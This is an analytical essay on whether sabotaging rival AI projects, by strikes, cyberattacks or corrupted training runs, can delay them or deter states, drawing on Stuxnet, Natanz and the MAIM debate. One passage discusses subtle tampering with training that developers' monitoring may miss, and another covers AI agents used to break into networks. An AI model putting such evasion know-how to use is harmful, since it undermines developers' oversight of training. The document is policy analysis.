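The loss of a site delayed its users much less. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that most customers resumed work in other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach. Those who had kept their only copy in the worst-hit zone fared worse. Amazon also kept building elsewhere. It planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure, and announced about $18 billion of data centres that year in Louisiana alone. A company building at that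 rate can lose some sites permanently and still end the year with more compute than it started with.

The comparison with a leading AI project has limits. The data centres that Iran hit in the first weeks of the war were not AI data centres, according to Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026). Large training runs need many chips in close communication, so a developer that lost its biggest site could not always move its work as easily as a bank moves its accounts. It might have to wait for another site of the same size or rearrange the training to run across several smaller ones.

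Epoch AI thought the war might affect AI more by deterring investors than through physical damage. Iran threatened Stargate UAE, a data centre under construction for OpenAI that is due to draw more than a gigawatt at first and eventually five. Even if no drone reaches it, companies may cancel projects in the Gulf because they expect the region to stay dangerous. But Epoch AI doubted that the Gulf would ever have hosted more than about a tenth of the world's AI data centres. It did not expect the war to derail the global growth of compute unless the war escalated dramatically. Companies that cancel a data centre in the Gulf can build one in another country instead. Attacks in the United States would be harder to avoid, because Epoch AI says AI data centres are disproportionately located there.

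### Losing access to chips for good

Export controls give a rough idea of how much a lasting loss of computing power could delay a project. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, has relied partly on chips in data centres abroad. In November 2026 a new American rule began requiring licences for advanced chips that supply Chinese companies with significant computing power from abroad. The Business Times reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost the overseas chips entirely.

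Unlike the delay in the first table, this one would grow with each release, because Moonshot would lose a source of supply and not just a stock of chips. If releases now come about six months apart and the time between them doubles, the next model is six months late, the one after it a year late, and the one after that 18 months late. This is a forecast, reported second-hand, and Moonshot might make up part of the loss with better methods or Chinese chips. But it is consistent with the strike model, in which cutting off supply matters much more than destroying what the owner already has.

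### How much a deniable attack could destroy

All the large delays in the strike model come from open war. Its author expects attackers to need several dozen targets, many of them on the territory of a nuclear power. A fire at one data centre might be an accident, but nobody would believe that fires at forty were, so the trade-off that Rovner and colleagues describe between an operation's scale and its secrecy would apply in full. Monthly attacks would be even harder to deny, and the owner would guard each new site more closely than the last.

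Saboteurs who want to stay hidden would therefore probably destroy a much smaller share of a country's compute. If they destroyed 5 per cent while the stock was doubling every nine months, the country would need 19 days to regain the compute it had before the attack. A project that needed four times that amount would be delayed by five days.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that even a successful cyberattack would reach only part of its target. It estimates that Stuxnet affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have affected. AI chips differ in make, location and operator, so the defenders would probably notice an attack and stop it before it had spread very far, perhaps just by switching off the power. MIRI concludes that such attacks would only slow a project down. By the fading formula, losing 11 per cent of the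 stock would delay a project by about six weeks at the present level of compute, and by about 11 days if the project needed four times as much.

Natanz offers some reason to expect a longer delay than the strike model predicts, because Iran also switched off many centrifuges that still worked. An AI developer that found an intruder might likewise shut down healthy data centres for weeks to inspect them. The strike model leaves out this self-inflicted damage, and secrecy may increase it, since an owner that doesn't know exactly what an attack destroyed has more to inspect.

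A single developer is also more exposed than a whole country. Suppose one site holds 40 per cent of a developer's compute (an invented figure) and a suspicious fire puts it out of action. If the developer cannot rent a replacement, it would take 4.4 months to regain its previous stock. That is a substantial delay for one company, but if a competitor in the same country were only two months behind, the country would reach the milestone at most two months late. Whether the attack counts as a success depends on whether the attacker fears one project or all of the country's projects.

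Deniability would also weaken the effect on investors, who avoid places where they expect attacks. If they mistake an explosion for an electrical fault, they have no special reason to expect further attacks. An attacker that wants to deter investment in a rival's data centres therefore has to let investors suspect sabotage.

### Corrupted training and lost staff

A saboteur can tamper with a training run without destroying any hardware. The strike model does not cover this kind of covert sabotage, and MIRI doubts that it would achieve much. Developers track a model's performance closely throughout training, so they may notice interference long before the run ends, and they can go back to the last good copy of the weights.

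Restarting from a saved copy still delays the project, and the length of the delay depends mainly on how long the tampering goes unnoticed. In a hypothetical 12-week run, a saboteur corrupts the run at the end of week 4, the developers notice at the end of week 10, and they need two more weeks to find the cause. They then restart from the copy saved in week 4 and finish eight weeks late. If they had noticed within a day and found the cause immediately, they would have lost almost no time. If they had noticed only after the run ended, they would have lost eight weeks plus the time it took to find the cause.

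MIRI's argument is therefore strong against crude interference but weaker against subtle interference, which MIRI acknowledges developers might not notice immediately. A model can score well on the usual measures and still be worse than it should have been at something nobody measured during training. Saved copies then help only if the developers can work out which ones don't have the fault. Even so, a hidden fault can seldom delay a project by much more than the time taken by the training run and the search for the cause, unless the saboteur gets back in or the developers fail to find it.

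MIRI's author also reports on tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies in a crisis. Players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, and both sides continued at a slower pace. He had not yet seen espionage, cyberattacks or even open strikes halt AI development altogether in a game. These games are weak evidence about what sabotage can really do, because they reflect what players and referees find plausible. They do suggest that people who have thought about the problem expect sabotage to cause a continuing slowdown more than a single long delay.

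The strike model also leaves out the loss of people. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) argues that a war which killed, drafted or displaced thousands of AI experts would plausibly set progress back by years. Experienced researchers are more like centrifuges than chips, because new ones arrive at a fairly steady rate and take years to train. But a campaign that removed thousands of people could not stay covert. AI systems also do a growing share of AI research, so losing a few researchers probably delays a project less than it used to, while losing the compute to run those systems delays it more.

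### AI systems as hackers and defenders

The best AI models can now find and exploit flaws in computer networks with little human help. This weakens MIRI's point about partial coverage. Varied hardware protects an owner partly because human attackers need a long time to study each kind of system, but an attacker with many capable AI agents could study several kinds at once. A state that could never have afforded another Stuxnet might be able to afford a similar attack.

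Defenders can use the same models to search their own software for flaws, watch for unusual activity and check training results for signs of tampering. A leading AI developer has an advantage here because it has the most capable models first and plenty of chips to run them on. A state far enough behind to want to sabotage the leader will usually have to attack with weaker models, unless it can steal or rent better ones.

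The attacker may still gain in the short run. An AI system can find a flaw in hours or days, but operators may need months to repair equipment that controls power and cooling because they cannot easily switch it off. Developers also create new ways in when they give AI agents wide access to their systems for research. These advantages could make break-ins more frequent without making each one much more destructive. This would suit an attacker that wants delay, because a chip project recovers quickly from one loss but not from a steady series of them. However, each new intrusion also gives the defenders another chance to find out who is responsible.

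## When a delay is worth having

A delay of a few weeks can be all an attacker needs or almost useless, depending on what else the attacker plans to do in that time. An estimate of the delay from sabotage therefore has to be compared with how long those other plans will take.

### What the attackers of Natanz wanted time for

Officials gave two main reasons for the cyberattacks on Natanz. President Obama told aides that if the attacks failed, sanctions and diplomacy would have no time to work, and Israel might bomb Iran and start a wider war, according to *Obama 'sped up' Iran cyberattacks*, The Irish Times' reprint of Sanger's 2012 report.

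To give sanctions and talks time to work, the sabotage had to set Iran's programme back by a long time. The interim deal came nearly four years after the centrifuges broke, but Iran lost only one to three months' production of low-enriched uranium. To restrain Israel, the sabotage only had to make Israeli leaders believe that the programme was delayed. American officials concluded that they could convince the Israelis only by involving them deeply in every part of the operation.

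The second purpose was thus to change an ally's decision, which did not require Iran to choose anything or even notice the attack. *The Trick to Sabotaging Iran*, a December 2011 article in The Diplomat by two Israeli analysts, suggested that Washington might see covert action as the only way to keep Israel from rushing into other options.

It is hard to know how well this worked. The New York Times' *Diplomacy and Sanctions, Yes. Left Unspoken on Iran?* cites the memoirs of Ehud Barak, a former Israeli defence minister, who wrote that Israel nearly attacked three times while Obama was president and came closest in 2012. By then the worm had been public for two years, so any reassurance it gave had probably weakened. Israel did not attack until 2025, but it had other reasons to wait, including American refusals to supply the bombs it wanted. Making Israel even slightly more patient was valuable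 to Washington, because classified war games had indicated that the United States could not stay out of a war Israel started.

Christopher Ford, an American specialist in nonproliferation, argued in *Nonproliferation and Covert War* (2011) that a covert campaign might be worth continuing even after Iran had a bomb, to show other governments the consequences of building one. The sabotage would then be meant to deter countries that had not been attacked, rather than to delay Iran.

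### What time could be for in AI

People who want to slow AI down usually want time for safety research, a verified agreement or better defences. Barnett and Scher think learning to build superhuman AI safely could take decades. An agreement might take less time, but governments would need ways to check each other's compliance. Delaney argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a standoff based on sabotage also needs such checks to last, because a government that doubts its rival's restraint has a reason to try to build superintelligence first.

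Using a delay to build defences against AI-assisted attacks, for example with engineered diseases, is less certain to help. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about such defences because some technologies seem much easier to use as weapons than to defend against. If that is right, defenders could still be behind after a long delay.

A government may also want to keep its lead over a rival, or to catch up with one. In that case it cares who reaches the capability first, and may not mind if the capability arrives soon.

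### Absolute and relative delay

An absolute delay means everyone reaches a capability later, while a relative delay means one competitor falls behind the others. The same attack can produce a large relative delay and a small absolute one.

In a hypothetical example, country B is 12 months from a dangerous capability and country A is 15 months away. Researchers have just begun a two-year safety programme. A's saboteurs then set B back by six months.

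| | No attack | Attack, and A carries on | Attack, and A waits for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B reaches the capability | Month 12 | Month 18 | Month 18 |
| A reaches the capability | Month 15 | Month 15 | Month 18 |
| Safety work unfinished when the first country gets there | 12 months | 9 months | 6 months |

The attack turned A's three-month deficit into a three-month lead, so it succeeded completely if A wanted to win the race, but it failed if A wanted the safety work finished first. The world gained only three months from B's six-month setback, because A arrived three months after B would have. For the world to gain all six months, A would have to slow down too, and so would any third country close behind.

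The extra months might still be useful. If each month of research makes the eventual system a little safer, three extra months help somewhat, but if the research is useful only once it is complete, they don't help at all. Delaney recommends investing in safety research partly because it shortens the pause the world would need, so a government that pays for such research gets more benefit from any delay.

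A relative delay can also become an absolute one if the new leader chooses to use its lead to proceed more cautiously. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of a race to human-level AI, finds that a leader can put safety first while reliable monitoring shows that its rival is far from deploying a system. In the example, A can safely wait until month 18 only if it knows that B won't be ready sooner. A saboteur that cannot measure the damage it has done does not know how long it can wait.

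The lead may also be short-lived. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) mentions analysts who think espionage would quickly erase any advantage. If B can steal A's finished model in month 15, the sabotage has delayed B by three months rather than six.

### Early and late attacks

Attacks on the chip supply delay an AI project most if they come years before it would finish, but at that point there is little evidence that the project will ever be dangerous. By the time the evidence is better, the owner has already installed most of the chips it needs.

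AI capabilities are harder to count than planes or missiles, and Rendall and colleagues consider current measurements of them imprecise and often wrong. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a critic of the MAIM proposal doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress could be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. Delaney points out that a government could also add computing power in small steps, so that no single step gives its rivals a clear reason to act.

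Waiting for better evidence is also dangerous. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues for conservative limits on AI development now, because nobody can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear and the world has to stop before anyone has trained a system that has them. This is a good argument for an early agreement but a weaker one for early sabotage, because unnecessary limits would lose the world some progress, while an unnecessary attack could start a war.

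In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash examine whether governments might go to war over AI. According to the abstract, which an Argentine university's website reproduces in *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty might make the pressure to attack especially strong, or it might discourage leaders from taking great risks when they cannot judge how large or distant the danger is.

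Whether to attack early or wait depends on how likely the project is to become dangerous and how long each attack would delay it. Suppose that an early attack would delay a project by 24 months and a late one by four (both figures are invented). Delaying a harmless project gains the attacker nothing, so if the chance that the project will become dangerous is *p*, an early attack gains 24*p* useful months on average. A government that waits until the danger is clear attacks only dangerous projects, so each attack gains the full four months. When *p* is below one in six, waiting gains more useful time per attack.

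A government that waits to attack gains a delay of four months in cases where attacking early could have gained 24. If the downsides of attacking are small, it may prefer to attack early even when it thinks the danger is unlikely. Deniable sabotage has smaller downsides than open war, so it is better suited to early use. But an attack small enough to stay deniable is unlikely to gain anything like 24 months.

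Nuclear programmes present the same problem. Eisenstadt (2025), in *Attacking Iran's Nuclear Program*, notes that Iraq and Syria each depended on a single reactor when Israel bombed their programmes, and that replacing the reactor or developing another route to a bomb could take at least five to seven years. Iran had spread its centrifuges over many sites by 2025, and Eisenstadt thought it could rebuild a significant enrichment capacity within a year or two if it moved quickly. The attack on Iraq gained more time, but Iraq did not yet have an organised weapons programme, and the attack gave Saddam Hussein a reason to start one.

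### The quality of time gained by force

Even a long delay may be hard to use if the attack has made the rival hostile and secretive. According to the paper that models open strikes on computing power, the victim would move its leading projects to hardened sites, put them under military or intelligence supervision and concentrate on capabilities that could defeat the attacker. An attacker that feared an unsafe AI system would face a project that was harder to inspect and more clearly designed for war. If the attacker instead feared domination by its rival, it would have given the rival a reason to treat it harshly after winning.

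Iran reacted similarly after the 2021 attack on the Karaj workshop, moving centrifuge production to underground sites at Isfahan and Natanz, according to Eisenstadt. Secrecy is especially harmful if the attacker wanted time to reach an agreement. Barnett and Scher think early agreements to avoid secret AI projects may be essential, because without them governments may never trust each other's declarations. Maher objected to the covert campaign against Iran on similar grounds.

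Sabotage can delay an agreement by more than it delays the project. To use invented numbers again, if sabotage delays a project by six months but the resulting mistrust adds nine months to negotiations over inspecting it, the project is three months closer to completion when the agreement comes into force than it would have been without the attack. An attack doesn't cause this mistrust while it stays undiscovered, but if the victim discovers it during the talks, they have reason to wonder what else the other side is hiding.

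The usual reply is that a delay may still be worth having even if it leaves the target hostile. Ford thought that delaying tactics should be judged by what might happen in the time they gain, and that they could suit a strategy of regime change, which does not need the target's goodwill. Eisenstadt observes that the strikes on Iraq and Syria left time for unforeseen events. The Gulf War of 1991 led to the dismantling of Iraq's nuclear programme, and civil war broke out in Syria four years after Israel bombed its reactor.

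These cases show that a delay can be useful without a plan for it, though luck played a large part in them. Iraq was close to being able to make a bomb when it invaded Kuwait and brought on the Gulf War. Both countries were also set back by years, whereas a few weeks' delay to an AI project leaves little time for a change of government or a helpful accident.

If sabotage delays a rival's AI project but leaves the rival hostile, the usefulness of the delay depends mainly on whether the attacker needs the rival's cooperation. A government can repair weaknesses in its own networks while its rival distrusts it, but it cannot conclude an inspection agreement without that rival. Safety research falls in between. The attacker can do the research alone, but it also needs the rival to adopt the results, and a government may be reluctant to accept safety advice from the country that sabotaged it.

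People also disagree about how much they would sacrifice for more time, and estimating the length of the delay can't settle that. Delaney points out that if making superintelligence safe is nearly impossible without a long pause, a forced slowdown could be worth some risk of war. But if nuclear war is bad enough and sabotage makes it likely enough, avoiding escalation should come first.

### Repeated sabotage

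A saboteur whose attacks each gain only a little time might hope that the delays will add up. The New York Times describes the covert actions against Iran as setting its programme back "repeatedly, if briefly". Eisenstadt uses "mowing the grass" for a years-long campaign that damages whatever the target rebuilds.

Each attack makes later ones harder, because investigators find the flaw or the disloyal employee, and managers buy spares, change suppliers and watch more closely. When the worm escaped from Natanz in 2010, Obama's advisers could not tell him how much Iran knew about the code. He let the attacks continue, but Iran now knew what to look for. Barnett and Scher ask whether the number of usable methods might eventually fall to zero, which would make a standoff based on sabotage unstable in the long run.

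If each attack gains a fraction *r* of the time that the previous one gained, and the first gains *d* months, even an endless campaign gains only

$$\text{total delay} = \frac{d}{1-r}$$

If *d* is six months and *r* is 0.6, both invented values, the total delay never exceeds 15 months, which is too short for a two-year programme of safety work. With the same *d*, the total reaches two years only if *r* is at least 0.75. The result depends heavily on how quickly the defenders learn. Better AI hacking tools could supply new methods and keep *r* high for a while, though the defenders will have similar tools.

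The returns from sabotaging Iran's nuclear programme seem to have fallen considerably. In 2011, The Diplomat's analysts already doubted that sabotage could hold back such a large and dispersed programme for long, and warned that many small attacks might together push Iran into a war that no single attack would cause. Eisenstadt thinks the campaign had reached diminishing returns by 2021 and may even have become counterproductive. Israel then apparently stopped its most conspicuous operations because it was unwilling to back them up with open force.

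He thought bombing could make covert action useful again by damaging the programme so badly that saboteurs could hold back its recovery. A state using this approach against a leading AI project would first have to bomb a nuclear power, and would find it hard to deny the bombing.

### When sabotage for delay succeeds

Sabotage for delay achieves its aim if the attacker finishes a task it had to finish before the target reached the milestone, and would otherwise have run out of time. This is easiest when the task is short and already under way. A three-week delay might let software companies fix flaws that a rival's next model would soon have found, but it would make little difference to research that needs decades.

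The attacker also has to delay the right projects. If it wants to keep a lead, it needs to slow only its rival, but by more time than the rival can make up through theft or faster work. An attacker that wants more time for safety has to slow every leading project, including its own. Sabotage alone cannot do that, so the attacker must also be willing to restrain its own developers and have some way of dealing with other countries.

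One of Eisenstadt's conditions for a successful attack on Iran is a plan for using the time gained. He wanted the attackers to spend that time persuading Iran not to rebuild, and keeping enough political support for further action if it did. An attacker without such a plan may still be lucky, as Israel was in Iraq and Syria. Otherwise the target will reach the same milestone a little later, probably with better defences, and the attacker will face the same decision with fewer ways of getting in.

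## Whether the threat of sabotage would make a state give up an AI project

Supporters of MAIM hope to deter bids for superintelligence as well as delay them. They argue that no great power can tolerate a rival being the only one with superintelligence, and that AI projects are easy enough to sabotage that an owner who expects an attack will see no point in trying to build it. They therefore expect the great powers to hold back and let each other inspect their work.

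Delaney restates the argument with China as the saboteur and the United States as the owner, and gives a personal probability for each step. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence (70 per cent). If it does expect this, it will attack and delay American AI by at least six months (60 per cent). If that happens, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent). Multiplying the three gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three steps happen.

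Delaney calls this the chance that the standoff slows AI by at least six months, but the first two steps are enough for that delay, and their combined probability is 42 per cent. The third step adds an American decision to stop. On these guesses, sabotage is considerably more likely to delay the project than to make its owner give in. The figures leave out the outcome that MAIM's supporters want most, in which the United States never starts the project because it expects a Chinese attack.

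### Whether a rival's superintelligence is intolerable

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the proposal against its critics. They think a state with superhuman AI scientists could develop new weapons fast enough to overcome even nuclear deterrence. The most likely route to this capability is what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without people. This would also raise the risk of losing control of the AI, because people would supervise little of the work.

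In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that one country would get so far ahead. When they wrote, China was about six months behind the United States, and it could probably steal a finished American model. It could also protect its nuclear forces well enough to retaliate. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon, who contributed to Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence.

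Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a gap of a few months could become decisive once AI systems do the research, because each month would then bring much more progress. This is a good answer if AI systems do take over the research, but it does not address theft. A supporter of MAIM who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's article suggested counting theft as sabotage, since it narrows the gap. But a government that can copy its rival's model has less reason to wreck the project, and so less reason to threaten it.

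Whether a government attacks depends on what it believes about superintelligence, even if that belief is wrong. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND says most reports on official opinion in China describe officials as seeing a gradual competition with no approaching moment of defeat. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still thought China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that Chinese analysts are surely as alert as American ones, and that intelligence agencies and cyber commands need little excuse to spy and prepare attacks. That is probably true, but a government that routinely prepares attacks would not routinely order one against a nuclear power.

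High stakes also make the owner harder to deter. If superintelligence would let a state dominate its rivals permanently, the owner's motive to continue is as strong as its rivals' strong motive to sabotage the project. MIRI concludes that the prospect of a mere delay is too weak to deter a highly motivated state from seeking that advantage.

### Whether a saboteur could carry out the threat

Besides the size of the data centres, Hendrycks and Khoja point to lax security at most laboratories and fragile supply chains for the best chips. An owner could fix these weaknesses, but doing so would take time and money that it needs for the race.

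Wildeford and Delaney doubt that attacks would work reliably, because an owner can rebuild a data centre or move the training elsewhere. They also point out that the owner can deter the saboteur. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Mazarr adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The model of open strikes discussed earlier involves hitting only several dozen targets, but that would still start a war.

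Hendrycks and Khoja object that these critics judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear deterrence, which depends on retaliation. They argue that a state would sabotage an AI project it saw as an imminent threat even if no one had attacked that state, so it would not need forces that could survive a first strike. This distinction is sound, but it does not make sabotage more reliable. A pre-emptive attack still has to work, and the project's owner has to believe beforehand that it will.

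### How reliable sabotage has to be

The best-known objection comes from Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, stopping AI development would have "essentially the same costs" as suffering an attack, because the owner loses the programme either way and so may as well try to continue it.

A simple calculation shows when this objection holds. Suppose an attempt costs *K*, succeeds with probability *p* and is worth *V* if it succeeds. Stopping is worth nothing. On average the attempt gains *pV* and costs *K*, so it pays as long as

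$$p > \frac{K}{V}$$

With the invented values *K* = 10 and *V* = 100, the owner should try if its chance of success is above 10 per cent. If the project would certainly succeed without sabotage, the saboteur has to defeat more than nine attempts in ten to make the owner give up. If it would have only a 60 per cent chance, the saboteur has to defeat more than five-sixths of the attempts that would otherwise succeed.

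The same calculation applies after each failure. An owner with a 20 per cent chance each time needs five attempts on average, which cost 50 in total and bring in 100. If each attempt takes a year, sabotage delays this owner by about four years on average, but the owner never has a reason to stop.

*K* includes only what the owner has yet to spend. Once nine-tenths of the money is spent, the remaining cost is 1 and the attempt pays at any chance of success above 1 per cent. The threat of sabotage therefore gives the owner less reason to stop as the project nears completion, even though its rivals are most afraid then. *K* may also fall between attempts. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, models how the cost of reproducing a capability tends to drop once someone has demonstrated it, as hardware and methods improve and knowledge spreads. Nobody has demonstrated superintelligence,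 but better methods would still make a second attempt cheaper.

The calculation assumes that the owner cares only about the average result. MIRI notes that governments often dislike risk, so a high chance of losing a huge investment might deter them even if the average result would justify trying. It also warns that fear of a rival could make leaders accept risks they would normally refuse. The 90 per cent figure is therefore only a rough guide, but with stakes this high, occasional sabotage falls far short of what would deter the owner.

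### When the delay is longer than the lead

So far the owner either succeeds fully or fails, but sabotage is more likely to delay success. The effect of a delay on the owner's decision depends on its lead over the next competitor. If the owner leads by six months and loses three, it still finishes first and the prize is worth as much as before. If it loses nine months, it finishes second. If second place is worth only 20, the owner needs a better than even chance of finishing at all, since 10/20 is 50 per cent. A delay can therefore lead the owner to give up even when it doesn't threaten to stop the project, if the race is close and first place is worth much more than second.

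Two things limit how far the risk of losing first place would push the owner to give up its project. First, the owner can sabotage its competitor in return, which may restore the lead. Second, the owner can lose first place only to a developer that is still racing, and a saboteur that keeps racing gives the owner a poor reason to stop. MAIM's supporters want both powers to hold back. If the saboteur does so, the owner would lose first place through a delay only if a third developer were close behind.

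### Punishing failure and rewarding restraint

A saboteur can also threaten to harm things unconnected with the project. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* includes such punishment in a formula for a nuclear first strike, where failure to disarm the enemy brings retaliation. If the owner of an AI project would lose an additional *D* by failing, an attempt is worthwhile when its chance of success is above (*K* + *D*)/(*V* + *D*). A punishment of 50 raises the threshold from 10 to 40 per cent. The paper argues that the AI race has no credible equivalent of nuclear retaliation. Mazarr makes a similar point about timing, since a state that reaches superintelligence before its rivals attack could stop them from attacking. The formula allows for this by applying *D* only when the attempt fails.

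MIRI thinks MAIM would probably be too weak without such punishment, but considers the punishment much more dangerous than attacking only the project. The saboteur would have to convince a nuclear power that it was ready for a wider fight, and might then have to fight.

The objection by Rehman and colleagues also assumes that an owner who stops gets nothing. If its rival stops too, the owner avoids being dominated and may avoid a disaster caused by uncontrolled AI. If stopping is worth *H*, all the terms together give

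$$p > \frac{K + H + D}{V + D}$$

| Case (all values invented) | Attempt pays if its chance is above | Share of otherwise certain successes that sabotage must defeat |
|---|---|---|
| Cost 10, prize 100 | 10% | 90% |
| Only 1 of the cost is still to come | 1% | 99% |
| Delay makes the owner second, and the prize falls to 20 | 50% | 50% |
| Failure brings a punishment of 50 | 40% | 60% |
| Stopping is worth 40 | 50% | 50% |
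| Punishment of 50, and stopping is worth 40 | 67% | 33% |

A promised benefit of 40 for stopping raises the threshold more than a punishment of 50 does, and is much less likely to start a war. This is consistent with Pauly's explanation of the 2015 deal, which is that Iran gave way once it believed that doing so would bring relief.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the race as its advocates see it. Each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is then better whatever the rival does. Suppose that successful sabotage leaves a lone racer with nothing. If sabotage succeeds more than a quarter of the time, racing alone is worth less than 3 on average, so a state that trusts its rival to hold back will do the same. A state that expects its rival to race will still race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum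 warn that only the order of these numbers matters, so the quarter is only an illustration. The example does show that sabotage can succeed far less often and still deter a state when both sides already prefer mutual restraint and can verify it.

### Deterring one method instead of the whole project

Hendrycks and Khoja also reply that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a state from seeking superintelligence. Rivals could threaten to sabotage projects that use the most dangerous methods, especially a recursion, and so push the owner towards safer methods. The owner would also have to spend money on protection. If it protected its projects heavily and refused to negotiate, other states would have clearer evidence that its intentions were hostile.

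Protection costs slow the project, which is denial, and better evidence helps the saboteur decide what to do next. Neither gain depends on the owner changing its mind. Pushing the owner towards safer methods, however, would be coercion, and it would be easier than making the owner give up the project.

For example, suppose a recursion costs 10, has a 60 per cent chance of success without sabotage and is worth 100 if it succeeds, for an average gain of 50. A slower method with people in charge has the same cost and chance of success but is worth only 40, for an average gain of 14. The owner prefers the recursion until sabotage brings its chance of success below 24 per cent. To make the owner switch to the slower method, the saboteur has to defeat only about three-fifths of the recursions that would have succeeded, compared with five-sixths to make the recursion worse than doing nothing.

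To change the owner's decision, the saboteur has to leave the slower method alone, and the owner has to know that the slower method will be spared. If attacks seem to hit every kind of AI work, the owner has no reason to choose the safer kind. The owner may even prefer the recursion, because it could finish before the next attack.

### When the owner is a company

Private companies make many of the decisions about American AI. A company gets only part of the benefits of superintelligence, so *V* may be lower for it than for its government. If the company's share is 30 out of 100 and it pays the full cost of 10, it needs a 33 per cent chance of success instead of 10 per cent. Its investors may also withdraw sooner than a government would. But if the government subsidises the work because it fears losing the race, the chance of success the company needs falls again.

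A company also has an existing business to lose. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two profit-seeking firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed pace. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, both are exposed to a disaster that would permanently end their profits. For two equally advanced firms at the limit of what is safe, keeping pace with safety is worth more than racing when the yearly risk of disaster is at least

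$$(1-g) \times \text{growth rate of profits when both race}$$

where *g* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If profits would grow at 20 per cent a year and safety advances at half the top speed, a yearly risk of 10 per cent is enough. Racing can still be an equilibrium at that risk, because neither firm gains by slowing down alone.

An expected attack might have a similar effect to the disaster in the model if it came only when a firm went too far. The required risk of disaster is so low because a disaster would end both firms' profits for good. A fire at one site would cost a firm much less, and its competitor might gain. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they release them, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

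A foreign saboteur may also have trouble finding someone who can meet its demand. The company might not be able to grant inspections or speak for its competitors, and its government might not control the company. MIRI suggests that a government could let companies press ahead because it fears that interfering would spoil its chance of winning. Delaney expects the American government to take more control once attacks begin. That would give the saboteur someone to bargain with, but it could turn a commercial project into a national one with more money and a larger *V*.

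### Red lines and inspection

A state that wants to avoid sabotage has to know what would provoke it. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the red line at a huge fleet of AI systems that develop the next generation of AI with full autonomy. An owner could approach this line in small steps, just as it could add computing power gradually. Rendall and colleagues think AI coding agents may already be an early stage of self-accelerating research, so a rival would have to judge how much human involvement is too little.

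Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise threshold. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to sufficiently destructive cyberattacks on vital infrastructure without saying how destructive, and no country has taken down the American power grid. But a vague threat is probably less effective against gradual automation, because companies have good reasons to automate a little more of their research every month and no commercial reason to attack a foreign power grid.

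Rivals also have to detect when someone crosses the line. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that governments could miss important advances or mistake normal work for a threat and attack needlessly. MAIM's supporters expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspections, which would reduce both errors. MIRI calls this circular because a state cannot make the threat until it has the inspections it needs to detect a breach.

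Espionage could give governments enough information to begin bargaining over AI. Barnett and Scher point to precedents in the Treaty on Open Skies, which let countries fly reconnaissance aircraft over each other's territory, and in nuclear treaties that combined national spying with shared verification. But satellite pictures can show a data centre without showing how much of the research inside it is automated, so the early bargaining would probably concern chips and buildings.

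Some people in the industry already favour pursuing inspection through talks instead of threats. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to develop the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. IFP recommends preparing verification measures through the existing dialogue with China. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt unless someone could detect and stop violations. Sabotage could in theory enforce an agreement that the parties reached for reasons other than the threat of sabotage.

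RAND researchers prefer to make AI projects harder to attack. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China promise not to pre-empt each other's AI progress, and that they spread out and protect their systems. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also argues for a more resilient AI industry, partly to avoid disrupting American progress. Such protection conflicts with MAIM. It raises *p* for every project, including dangerous ones, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja want rivals to avoid hardening that others could see as a drastic escalation.

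### If the saboteur admits nothing

Wildeford and Delaney say one weakness of MAIM is that sabotage is hard to attribute. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the risk of sabotage can deter a state even if nobody can attribute it. They also say that if other communication fails, early attacks serve as the message that the owner has crossed a line. A reader could accept the claim about risk and still doubt the claim about messages.

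An owner that expects somebody to ruin its project has a reason to give up, even if it never learns who is responsible. In the formula, sabotage that nobody admits to can still lower *p*, and a delay can still make the owner lose first place. An owner that does not suspect sabotage might lose confidence in its own work, but it has received no threat.

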